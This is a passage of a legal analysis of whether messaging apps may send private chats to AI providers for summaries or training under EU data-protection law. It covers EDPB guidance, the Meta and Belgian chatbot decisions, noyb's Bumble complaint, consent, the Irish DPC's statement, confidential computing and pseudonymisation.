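An app that bans training on its own chats may still buy access to a model whose developer broke the law when collecting other data. In Opinion 28/2024, the Board considered whether that breach affects later users of the model.

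The answer depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB rejects some developers' argument that a finished model never does because it is only a set of numbers. It treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data, intentionally or not, through queries. This assessment must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

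If the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and unlawful training shouldn't affect what others do with it. The app still needs a legal basis for sending messages to the model, but it can assess that separately.

If personal data remains in the model, a different company that deploys it should first have made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The Board mentions two things to look at: where the data came from, and whether an authority or a court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed where the deployment creates greater risks. (Where the developer deploys its own model, the Board leaves the consequences to a case-by-case assessment.)

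For a messaging company, this means asking the AI provider about its training data, searching for decisions against the provider, and keeping a record of both. The company can rarely inspect the training data, and the Board doesn't require it to guarantee that the model was trained lawfully. But a company that plans to process millions of private chats can't reasonably rely on the provider's marketing material alone. If a regulator later rules against the developer, the company should repeat the assessment.

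### Two rulings on training

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its AI on posts and comments that adult users in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began, but the court refused on 23 May 2025.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its AI and saw no less intrusive means that would be as effective, since the training needs large amounts of data that Meta couldn't fully anonymise. In weighing this interest against users' rights, it gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could also find. It acknowledged that the posts might include sensitive data and data about third parties and minors. But Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users through its apps, and they could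 keep their posts out by objecting or by making them non-public. Meta had also undertaken to leave out direct identifiers such as names, e-mail addresses and postal addresses. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead authority in the EU, had not moved to stop the training.

The court made only a summary assessment in these urgent proceedings, so its judgment is less authoritative than a full ruling. It still shows that a court can accept legitimate interest for training on a very large scale.

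The Belgian data-protection authority reached a more mixed result on 17 November 2026, which it announced in *L’APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* (2026). The case concerned an app for creating personalised chatbots. The complainants said the company had no valid legal basis for using people's conversations to train and run the chatbots. The authority divided the conversations into ordinary data and special-category data, such as information about health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs.

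For ordinary conversations, it accepted legitimate interest as the basis for training. It found that the company had a legitimate interest in making the chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, and that the training was necessary for this. Users of a chatbot could reasonably expect such training, and the company had put several safeguards in place. For sensitive conversations, the company needed explicit consent, which it didn't have.

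The authority also found that the company hadn't informed users well enough about either kind of data, although it had updated its privacy policy on ordinary data during the proceedings. It reprimanded the company and gave it four months to correct its training on sensitive data and what it tells users about that training. If the company misses that deadline, it will owe 1,000 euros a day for each breach it hasn't corrected, or 2,000 euros a day for both. The parties have 30 days to appeal.

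Neither case concerned messages between people. The Cologne court relied on the posts being public, and Facebook users could protect a post by changing its setting, but Ben has already chosen the private option. He was talking to Anna, while the Belgian authority relied on what people expect when they talk to a chatbot.

The Belgian decision supports training on Anna's own requests to an assistant, at least if they contain nothing sensitive. But once she pastes Ben's messages into a request, its reasoning no longer covers all of the text. A provider that wants to train on chats would also need a reliable way to separate sensitive data from ordinary data first, since Ben may mention a diagnosis and a football result in the same evening. Sorting the messages would itself mean processing both kinds of data.

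### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators may soon change the rules on legitimate interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that included a new Article 88c GDPR on AI.

According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the clause would have recognised the development and operation of AI as a possible legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test. Companies would also have had to provide safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. Because the clause included operation, it would have covered Anna's summary as well as training. The Commission made an exception where other EU or national laws explicitly require consent, which would include much of what the ePrivacy Directive protects.

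The EU's two data-protection bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported the idea in February 2026, provided that the law included safeguards. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were at first more hostile, and explicitly opposed Article 88c in their second compromise text, dated 15 April (Agence Europe, 2026). The clause was still missing in June. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), what remained of this and other dropped reforms had largely moved into recitals, the explanatory passages of an EU law, and into planned EDPB guidance.

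The clause came back after Ireland took over the presidency of the Council. In September, the campaign group noyb, which has filed a complaint against the dating app Bumble over AI-written messages, published and criticised a leaked Irish draft in *KI: EU-Mitgliedstaaten planen „digitale Enteignung“* (2026). The clause was now called Article 88bis. It was still in the text (ST 14756/26) when the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

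This is not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Until the new rules take effect, an app has to apply Article 6(1)(f) as it stands.

Commentators disagree sharply about what Article 88bis would do. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that it would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). On this reading, companies would still have to meet the balancing test, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Many AI companies already rely on that provision, and the new article would mainly settle whether they may.

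noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), reads the same text as making AI use automatically lawful. The group says that the law would simply assume that a company's interest overrides people's rights whenever it trains or uses an AI product. It adds that this would extend to people who were never customers of an AI company and to data from decades ago, including chats.

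The wording supports Cornelißen more. The Council referred to an existing legal basis that contains its own limit. If it had wanted to make AI use lawful in every case, it could have added a seventh legal basis to Article 6 or declared the processing lawful outright. Rudl also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis and that people keep a right to object. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), quotes the Council as wanting clarifications on the lawful ground and citing a "need to maintain appropriate safeguards".

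But noyb has a point about the clause's likely effect. Courts usually assume that legislators add a provision to change something, and a company would certainly argue that Article 88bis means judges should value AI development highly. ETUCE, a European federation of education unions, made this more cautious criticism of the leaked draft in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). It accepted that the balancing test would formally remain, but feared that the clause would tilt the balance by creating a presumption that AI processing has significant value for society. In its September statement, noyb also predicted that the weighing would favour AI in almost all cases, which is different from saying there would be no weighing. The fear of a tilted balance seems reasonable, but "automatically lawful" overstates what the Council agreed.

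The Council's safeguards are weaker than the Commission's. Under the Commission's clause, Ben could have objected without giving a reason, and the company would have had to stop. The Council refers instead to the ordinary right to object in Article 21, under which Ben must cite his particular situation and the company may continue if it demonstrates compelling grounds. noyb says this reference adds nothing because Article 21 applies anyway, which is true for processing under legitimate interest. However, Cornelißen reports that the right would cover AI processing on any legal basis. That would modestly extend current law, but it would not help Ben if the app relies on legitimate interest.

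If Article 88bis became law in this form, the app and the AI provider would no longer need to argue that AI is a legitimate interest. They would still have to show that they need Ben's messages and that his rights don't override their interest. The article also wouldn't remove the separate consent rule for communications. The changes to the ePrivacy Directive that Cornelißen describes concern cookies and other access to people's devices, not the confidentiality of messages under Article 5(1).

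## The view that people must be asked first

Privacy campaigners argue that an app needs people's consent under Article 6(1)(a) GDPR before it runs their data through another company's model, and must leave the data alone if they refuse or don't answer. When an app relies on legitimate interest instead, it decides for itself that its plans outweigh people's rights, and they can object only if they find out.

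The campaign group noyb has argued most persistently that people must be asked first. Its founder Max Schrems warned in September 2026 that the proposed EU changes would make everything people have ever typed into a digital system "fair game for AI corporations", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). The group has a reasonable point that a consent rule makes it the company's job to reach people.

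### The complaint against Bumble

noyb's closest case concerns the dating app Bumble, which has around 50 million users. In December 2023 Bumble added "AI Icebreakers" to the part of the app for people seeking friends. The feature sends profile data to OpenAI, whose model drafts an opening message from it. According to noyb's *Bumble's AI icebreakers are mainly breaking EU law* (2025), a pop-up told users "We use AI to help you get started with chatting" and invited them to press "Okay". If they closed it without doing so, it came back every time they opened the app.

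One user asked Bumble what it had done with her data. After several attempts, she received a copy of the data and an incomplete explanation, in which Bumble said it relied on legitimate interest. On 26 June 2025, noyb complained on her behalf to the Austrian data-protection authority. noyb asked the authority to stop the processing and make Bumble use a proper legal basis, and suggested a fine.

noyb (2025) begins by arguing that the interest Bumble stated only restates the processing. If a company's interest in using AI is that it wants to use AI, nobody can weigh that interest against anything. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but Bumble could easily have named a better interest, such as helping shy users to start a conversation. It may be too late to do so now, however. The Court of Justice ruled in *Mousse* (January 2025), a case about a French railway company that asked its customers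 for their titles, that a company can't rely on legitimate interest if it didn't tell people what the interest was when it collected their data. So a company that explains itself badly at the start may lose this legal basis even if it had a good interest all along.

noyb then argues that Bumble didn't need OpenAI, because a model run by Bumble itself would have done the job. This is plausible, since writing "I see you like climbing, where do you go?" is an easy task for a language model. In December 2023 Bumble could perhaps have replied that its own model would write worse messages, but that reply is much weaker today. The argument has a limited reach, though. Even with its own model, Bumble would still be using people's profiles to write messages and would need a legal basis for that. At most, noyb has shown that Bumble shouldn't have sent the data to another company.

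In the complaint, noyb also objects that Bumble sent whole profiles. A question about climbing requires only one hobby, but the complainant's profile included her sexual orientation, which Article 9 protects separately. This looks like noyb's strongest argument against what Bumble did, but Bumble could fix the problem without asking anyone for consent, by sending only the hobbies. A messaging app would find that harder, because chats don't have labelled fields that a program can leave out, as profiles do.

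Finally, noyb says the pop-up looked like a request for consent although Bumble wasn't relying on consent. Its lawyer Lisa Steinfeld said this gave users "a false sense of control". Bumble could answer that a company relying on legitimate interest has to inform people, and that a notice with a button is a normal way to do it. But a notice that keeps returning until people press "Okay" seems to be a request for agreement. If it was, and the agreement turns out to be invalid, Bumble can't switch to legitimate interest, because the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent rule that out. If the pop-up was only a notice, it may still have been misleading, which would breach the duty of fairness and transparency in Article 5(1)(a) but wouldn't prove that Bumble needed consent.

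The Austrian authority doesn't appear to have ruled on any of this. noyb still listed the case as pending about sixteen months after filing it.

Even a decision in noyb's favour would not apply directly to Anna and Ben, because Bumble sent profiles, not messages. But people write profiles for strangers to read, so if an app can't rely on legitimate interest to send those to OpenAI, it will struggle to do so for a private conversation. A decision in Bumble's favour would be a much weaker guide to messaging apps, since the authority might have relied on how many people could already see the profiles.

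The complaint is also mainly about inference. Bumble states that OpenAI may not use the data for training, and noyb doubts this. The doubt is understandable, since noyb says Bumble didn't tell the complainant specifically who received her data, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the profiles.

### What counts as consent

Bumble would have had trouble defending its pop-up as consent, because the GDPR requires much more than a click. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 sets further conditions for how a company must ask for consent and what happens when people withdraw it.

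Consent is freely given only if Anna can refuse without suffering for it. Under Article 7(4), a regulator must pay particular attention to whether the company makes a service depend on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. The app can deliver messages without AI, so it shouldn't lock Anna out of her chats because she declines summaries. It can withhold the summaries, since it can't write them without processing her messages.

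Training is different, because the provider can summarise the chat without training on it. If the app gives summaries only to people who also allow training, their consent to the training is probably not freely given. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice said that people who refuse processing that the contract doesn't require must not have to give up the service entirely, but that the company may offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". An app might therefore be allowed to charge a reasonable price for summaries without training.

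Consent must be specific, which means it must relate to a particular purpose. A request like "Help us bring you AI" doesn't identify one. The app should ask Anna separately about summaries and training, so that she can accept the first and refuse the second.

Anna must also know what she is agreeing to, including who the controller is and why it wants the data, at a minimum. Bumble's pop-up, as noyb quotes it, referred to members' profile information but didn't mention OpenAI or say that another company would receive the data. An agent makes this condition harder to meet, because neither Anna nor the app knows in advance which chats the agent will open to carry out a request. CNIL's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note on the French regulator's website, discusses remedies including stricter rules on making agents' actions transparent and separate compartments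 in an agent's memory to stop it from accumulating data. Such compartments might let Anna agree to a search of one chat without agreeing to a permanent record of all of them.

"Unambiguous" rules out silence and settings that are on by default. In *Planet49* (October 2019), a case about cookies, the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. If an app switches on AI summaries for everyone and lets people turn them off, that opt-out isn't consent either, though it may help the app rely on legitimate interest.

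Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove that Anna agreed. If it asks for her consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must keep the request clearly separate and use plain language, so a sentence on page nine of the terms of service isn't enough. She can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. If she switched the feature on with one tap, the app can't make her write to customer support to switch it off.

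Withdrawal of consent causes little trouble for inference. The app stops sending Anna's chats to the provider, and what it did before she withdrew remains lawful. Withdrawal is a serious problem for training, because the provider can easily leave her messages out of its next model but can't easily remove them from models it has already trained. A provider that trains on the basis of consent should therefore be able to explain, before asking for it, what it will do when thousands of people withdraw. This is one reason companies might prefer to rely on legitimate interest even if they could persuade many users to consent.

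### Anna can't agree for Ben

Even if the app does all of this properly and Anna agrees, it still doesn't have Ben's consent. Under Article 4(11), a person agrees to the processing of data "relating to him or her", and Ben's hospital appointment relates to Ben. He could authorise Anna to agree for him, but he doesn't do so just by being in a chat with her.

This is the most serious objection to the consent view. It defeats the version in which the app asks only Anna and treats her answer as covering the whole chat, but supporters can still argue that the app should ask Ben too. If both of them use the same app, it could show him a request in the chat and summarise only Anna's messages until he accepts. The summary would often be useless, though supporters can fairly reply that the GDPR doesn't guarantee anyone a good one.

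But the app can't ask Ben's sister, whose new address is in the chat. She may not have an account or know that Ben mentioned her. If the app needed consent from everyone whose data appears in a message, it could hardly summarise any normal conversation, since people often talk about other people. So consent can be the main legal basis for such a feature but probably not the only one. Even an app that asks everyone in the chat needs another basis for the people they mention, and the only realistic candidate is legitimate interest.

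An app could take this further and rely on consent for Anna and legitimate interest for everyone else, including Ben. The GDPR doesn't prevent a company from using different legal bases for different people. Anna's agreement would then show that she really wants the summary, which helps the app to establish an interest. It wouldn't make the effect on Ben any smaller, so the app would still have to win the argument about his rights. (The ePrivacy Directive has its own consent rule, which the app must satisfy separately.)

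### Consent is not the default

The other main objection is that the GDPR doesn't rank its legal bases, so a company that meets the conditions for legitimate interest doesn't also have to explain why it didn't ask for consent. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, a developer can rely on legitimate interest even to train AI on data scraped from the web, if it passes the three-step test.

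This is correct, so "people must be asked first" can't be a general rule of the GDPR for ordinary personal data. It could still be right for private messages. If a company fails the three-step test and no contract with Ben covers the processing, his consent is the only realistic legal basis left. The disagreement is therefore about whether the company passes the test.

The comparison with scraping also helps noyb in one respect. The EDPB accepts that a scraper might not have to inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But if Ben uses the messaging app, it already reaches him many times a day, so the company that runs it can't say it had no way of contacting him.

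### Ireland's statement on private messages

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU authority for many large technology companies, took a firm position on AI training. The DPC (2026) said it had spent recent weeks discussing AI agents and similar tools with a number of global companies, several of which had planned to train their models on data these tools extracted from private messaging services.

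The DPC objected to training on private communications, and those companies committed not to do it. It called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and "not compliant with the GDPR". It was particularly concerned about people in Ben's position, who probably don't know that someone they write to has connected an agent. It promised to make sure the companies keep their commitments, and to take further regulatory action where necessary.

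This is the clearest view any EU regulator has published on the subject, but it's much less than a ruling. The DPC doesn't name the companies, so users can't check whether their provider is among them. It also doesn't publish the commitments, so users can't tell whether, for example, a company promised never to train on messages that its agent reads or only not to do so for now.

The statement is also not a formal decision. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) distinguishes supervision from formal inquiries, and describes supervision as a voluntary process that lets the DPC influence a product before any processing begins. The recent talks seem to have been supervision. A formal inquiry could have ended in a reasoned decision, which other EU authorities could comment on in draft and the company could challenge in court. A statement offers none of that,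 and doesn't bind a judge or another country's regulator. But the difference may not matter much in practice to the companies that made the commitments, because the authority that would investigate them has already told them what it thinks.

More importantly, the DPC doesn't give its legal reasoning. It cites no article of the GDPR, so it's unclear whether it thinks the companies lacked a legal basis, failed to inform people, or both. The phrase "serious intrusion" sounds like the balancing test, and the remark about people who don't know about the agent fits both that test and the duty of transparency.

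It's also unclear whether consent would have made the training lawful. The DPC said that companies may not train on special-category data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which leaves a lawful route. It made no such exception for private communications. Read literally, this would bar anyone from ever training on a private message, even if both people in the chat had volunteered it for that purpose. That seems too strong, as the GDPR generally lets people agree to a specific use of their own data. More likely, the DPC was rejecting these companies' plan to train on people's messages, often without their knowledge.

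So the DPC's statement supports noyb's conclusion about private messages, but not a general duty to ask before training. The DPC also reminds people of their right to opt out of AI training, a right that makes sense only if some training can lawfully start without consent.

The statement also covers only training. The DPC says it will continue to assess other issues with AI agents, but it doesn't say whether an agent may read Ben's messages to answer Anna's question. noyb's complaint doesn't settle this either, because it is about inference on profiles. So neither case has yet produced a regulator's answer on running a model on someone else's private messages at a user's request.

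### Why Belgium accepted training and Ireland did not

Less than three weeks before the DPC's statement, the Belgian authority had accepted legitimate interest as a basis for training on ordinary chatbot conversations. The facts were different enough to explain most of the gap between the two authorities' positions, so the contrast doesn't establish that Belgium is more lenient than Ireland.

The most important difference is who wrote the text. The Autorité de protection des données relied on what people expect when they type to a chatbot, but an agent also collects messages from people like Ben, who had no reason to read the agent maker's privacy policy and no obvious way to opt out. This difference alone could reverse the result of a balancing test.

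The source of the data also differed. The Belgian company used conversations from its own product to make that product's answers more coherent. The companies in the Irish talks wanted to take data from messaging and email services, where people had written for another purpose. An agent can also reach far more data than a user would type into a chatbot. The DPC speaks of access "on an unprecedented scale", and one connected account may contain ten years of messages from hundreds of people.

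Safeguards may also be part of the explanation. The Belgian authority gave weight to several safeguards the company had put in place, but the DPC doesn't mention what the companies in its talks had offered. They may have offered very little, or the DPC may have thought that no safeguard would be enough.

Both authorities' other work suggests that they draw a similar line. The DPC hasn't opposed all training without consent, and it didn't insist that Meta or LinkedIn ask everyone first. When Meta trained on public posts in 2025, the DPC monitored the objection forms and required a report on the safeguards. It also noted that private posts were "not in scope". When LinkedIn planned to train on members' data, the DPC (2025) reviewed the company's documents, identified risks and made recommendations.

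In a preliminary decision from January 2026, the Belgian authority found no valid legal basis for sharing someone's private conversations in a work-related WhatsApp group, Lexgo reports. The case didn't involve AI, and the authority didn't rule definitively on the merits. But the decision suggests that the authority wouldn't treat Ben's messages to Anna like something he had typed into a chatbot.

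The Belgian authority and the DPC may still differ even on the same facts. The Belgian authority separated ordinary conversations from sensitive ones and allowed training on the ordinary part. The DPC treated all private communications the same way, whatever they contain. A provider following the Belgian method might argue that it can train on Ben's football results as long as it filters out his diagnosis. Under the DPC's approach, it couldn't use the football results either, because any use of a private conversation is an intrusion. The DPC's approach seems better suited to messages between people, since Ben's expectation of privacy doesn't depend on whether a sentence is about his health.

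Agents will probably be the hardest cases because they mix the two kinds of text. Suppose Anna asks her agent whether Ben is still coming on Saturday. The agent opens their chat and answers, "Yes, after his hospital appointment." Anna's question resembles the conversations in the Belgian case, but the answer repeats what Ben told her in private. A provider that trains on its record of this exchange is training on Ben's message, even if it never copies the chat. The DPC's objection covers data extracted "through interactions with an agent", which seems to include that answer. To avoid an objection from either authority, the provider would have to delete from its record everything the agent had read, and keep at most Anna's question.

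## The view that it is lawful if the provider cannot read the messages

Besides asking Ben first, the messaging app could build the feature so that the other company can't read his messages. Supporters say this design settles much of the legal question, because a provider that never sees the text can't log it, show it to contractors or train on it. A contract can only forbid these things, and neither Anna nor Ben can check whether the provider obeys.

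Meta, Apple and Telegram all promote AI features by saying, roughly, that the provider cannot read the messages. Their promises are mostly technical, so the legal argument has to rest on how the systems work. The three main designs differ in what they hide and from which companies.

### A model on the phone

In the simplest design, Anna's phone downloads a finished model from the AI provider once and keeps it, much as it might a spelling dictionary from another company. The phone decrypts Ben's messages as usual when they arrive. When Anna taps the button, the phone runs the model on the decrypted text and shows her the summary. The app's servers and the AI provider receive nothing, as long as the software doesn't send back logs or copies of the summary.

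Knodel and colleagues consider this the safest design and fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. They add the condition that a model may train on Ben's messages only if it is on his device or a recipient's.

The main obstacle to running the AI on the phone itself is computing power. When Knodel and colleagues looked at Samsung's phones in early 2025, most translations ran on the device but summaries ran in the cloud. Apple, too, still sends its most demanding AI tasks to servers.

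### Sealed hardware

The second design, confidential computing, processes messages on a server but tries to prevent the server's owner from reading them. Normally, whoever runs a computer can inspect its memory. Here, the processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine with keys that the owner can't obtain. The model still works on readable text, but only inside that virtual machine.

Anna's phone must also verify that it is connected to a sealed machine running the right software. The machine's processor therefore calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in. This signed report is called an attestation.

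Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated on 20 October 2026, describes how the pieces fit together when someone asks for a summary:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta, and encryption hides the messages from the relay.
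3. The sealed machine sends its attestation. The phone checks it against a log kept outside Meta, currently by Cloudflare, and sends no messages if the check fails.
4. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed machine hold.
5. The model writes the summary inside the sealed machine, which encrypts it for the phone and loses access to the messages when the session ends.

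The first two steps are useful even if Meta can't read the text, because they make it harder to attack a particular person. If Meta could recognise Anna's request and steer it to a chosen machine, a dishonest employee would only have to break into that machine.

Meta says its goal is that using the system doesn't make messages "available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else". Meta owns WhatsApp, so this isn't a transfer to an unrelated AI company. But a design that stops the app's own parent company from reading messages should be able to stop an unrelated provider too.

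Apple's Private Cloud Compute has involved another company since June 2026, when Apple began using Google's servers for some tasks. Before that, it ran only in Apple's own data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever the server running it is located. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. At launch, Apple acknowledged that the full protections would be phased in over the summer.

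Apple also shows a permission prompt before certain drawing features send data to Google Cloud, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026), published in July. This doesn't show that the law requires consent for sealed hardware, since a company may ask out of caution or courtesy. Only Anna would see a similar prompt for chats.

Telegram's Cocoon network is a harder case because the machines belong to whoever rents them out. Telegram uses it for channel posts, which usually have a large audience, and for drafts, which Anna writes herself. These uses raise fewer problems than summarising Ben's messages to her. In an ordinary chat, Cocoon could hide the messages from the owners of the graphics processors, but not from Telegram, which can already read them on its servers.

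### How well the seal holds

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Private Processing before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants examined the design, infrastructure and code in February 2025, with full access to the source code. The consultants found no indication that Meta could read users' data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards.

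Trail of Bits also found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. The firm says in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that those eight could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. One was that the WhatsApp app didn't check whether an attestation was recent, so an attacker who had stolen a sealed machine's keys might have passed off an ordinary computer as a sealed one. Meta fixed six of the eight, including this one, and partly fixed the other two. A second audit, by NCC Group, listed another 21 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

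These numbers show that many details have to be right for the provider to be unable to read the messages, so a regulator shouldn't accept that claim just because an app uses special chips. They don't show that the system is unsafe today, because an audit is meant to find and fix flaws before launch.

Physical attacks are a more lasting weakness. Hess and colleagues point out that the AMD processors aren't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, such as tampering with the memory chips, and they didn't test for them. They recommended that Meta put tamper-evident protection on its servers and document who has had custody of each processor. According to Meta's paper, the graphics processors' own memory is unencrypted, and so are the links between these processors when a model needs more than one. Meta relies partly on such fast connections being difficult to tap.

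A company that guards its own data centre can reduce this risk, but doing so is much harder in a network like Cocoon, where a stranger may have the machine at home. Telegram's *AI Summaries, New Design and More* (2026) describes each Cocoon request as securely encrypted, but encryption alone doesn't solve the problem, because the model has to work on readable text at some point.

The phone can confirm that a machine runs the software in the public log, but someone still has to check that this software is harmless. At the time of the audit, outside researchers couldn't rebuild it from public source code, which made a complete independent check difficult.

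Some text may leave the sealed machine by design. If a question needs current information, WhatsApp's AI can send a web search query, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary servers and on to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users see the queries or switch off web search. But the model may use details from the conversation in the query. If Anna asks for directions from the hospital to Ben's sister's flat, both addresses can fit within the 100 characters.

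### Removing names before sending

The third design is cheaper but protects less. The phone or the app's server replaces names, phone numbers and account names with labels, so that "Ben" becomes "Person 1", and keeps a list of the replacements. The AI provider summarises the altered chat, and the phone or the app puts the names back. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without the list, and the list is kept separately and protected (Article 4(5)).

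Replacing names hides them from the provider, but the provider can still read everything else. If the app's server makes the replacements, they hide nothing from the app. Knodel and colleagues, writing about training data, note that no method of identifying sensitive information is generally correct, because what is sensitive depends on context. A program can easily find a phone number, but it may miss "the flat above the bakery, where Mum used to live". Removing everything that might identify someone would also spoil the summary. Anna may need the sister's address, for example, and the model can't include it if it has been removed.

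### What an encrypted messenger may promise

Knodel and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2024, make four recommendations for AI in end-to-end encrypted services:

- A company shouldn't train a model that other people can use on encrypted messages.
- It should process messages on the user's device where possible. Elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use them without breaking encryption, and they should serve only that user's requests.
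- It shouldn't advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation.
- AI features should generally be off until users opt in, and companies should consider how consent works in groups.

Sealed hardware doesn't meet the second recommendation, because the text is readable inside the machine and its secrecy depends on the chips and the software around them. With end-to-end encryption, the server never has the key. Knodel and colleagues accept that sealed hardware is a substantial improvement on ordinary servers, but say companies shouldn't describe it as end-to-end encrypted.

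Fully homomorphic encryption could in principle offer the same kind of protection on a server. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer, so the server never needs readable text. It is currently far too slow for this use. Knodel and colleagues cite a company's estimate that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word.

These recommendations mainly address when a service can honestly claim end-to-end encryption, not whether it complies with the GDPR. An app that makes no such claim could send readable messages to a provider and still have a legal basis. Making the claim increases the app's risk, because its advertising affects what Ben can reasonably expect. If the app tells him that nobody else can read his messages and then sends them to a server, even a sealed one, it should explain the difference.

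### Personal data for one company but not for another

Supporters of this view can go further and argue that what the provider receives isn't personal data, in which case the GDPR wouldn't apply to the provider's part of the processing. The most relevant ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had arranged the transfer of a Spanish bank to a new owner. It then asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the Board could connect the codes to names. Several people complained that the Board's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte, and the Board replied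 that Deloitte had received no personal data. The case arose under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets the matching provisions of that regulation and the GDPR in the same way.

The Court first held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. Ben's messages would therefore relate to him at least when they express an opinion, even one about football.

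It then rejected the idea that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. They remain personal for whoever holds the list of names. But they may not be personal for a recipient if it cannot undo the protection while it controls the processing, and if the protection actually prevents it from identifying people by other means, including cross-checking with other information. A means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or impossible in practice, for example because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

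Finally, the Court assessed the duty to inform people from the position of the body that collects the data, at the time of collection. The Board knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell the writers about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court explained that this information helps people decide whether to hand over their data.

A private chat with the names removed will often fail the second condition. Deloitte received filtered answers to set questions about a bank's valuation, whereas the AI provider would receive a conversation in which Person 1 mentions a hospital appointment on Tuesday and his sister's new address. A simple search for the address can identify the sister, and then her brother. The provider may also have Ben's name and earlier questions on file because he uses its own chatbot.

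Some messages, such as "Can you bring the drill on Saturday?", probably identify nobody once the names are removed. But the app's operator can't know in advance which chats are like this, so it would be unwise to treat any of them as anonymous for the provider. The operator can't treat the messages as anonymous in its own hands at all, because it can link them to Ben's account.

Sealed hardware gives the company that owns the machines a better argument. If Google hosts a machine but can't see inside it and doesn't control its software, it may have no practical way to identify Ben. The argument is weaker for a company that writes and approves the software, because the software reads Ben's messages on that company's behalf. That is processing even if nobody at the company sees the text. *EDPS v SRB* was about comments that Deloitte's staff could read but not attribute, so it doesn't settle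 how the law treats a machine that reads text its operator can't see.

### The Council's Article 25a

The member states' governments want to write part of this ruling into the GDPR. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have changed the definition of personal data. Cornelißen reports that the Council kept the existing definition in its October 2026 negotiating position and instead proposed a new Article 25a on pseudonymisation, which isn't yet law. Under this article, pseudonymised data wouldn't be personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. If the third party passed the data to someone who can identify those people, that would again count as processing personal data.

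However, companies that process data on someone else's behalf, known as processors, would always remain under the GDPR. An AI provider that only summarises Anna's chat on the app's instructions is normally a processor. Article 25a would therefore not free it from the GDPR, however thoroughly the app had removed the names, and it would still need a contract under Article 28.

Oddly, the exclusion might leave a provider that trains its own model on the same pseudonymised chats with fewer duties than one that does less with Ben's messages. A provider training its own model is acting for its own purposes, so it could be a third party and try to rely on Article 25a. It would first have to be unable to identify anyone, though, which is difficult with private chats. The app would also still need a legal basis for disclosing the chats, because they remain personal data for the app.

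Under an earlier compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, controllers would remain fully responsible for determining and demonstrating whether others could re-identify people from pseudonymised data. A promise in the provider's terms not to try to re-identify people would help, but the app would also need to examine what the provider is technically able to do.

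### What design changes, and what it leaves to the app

Design matters for security under Article 32 GDPR, which requires measures appropriate to the risk and gives pseudonymisation and encryption as examples. The May text would have confirmed that pseudonymisation is one option and not compulsory in every case. Sealed hardware protects private messages far more than removing names does, because it also covers what people wrote.

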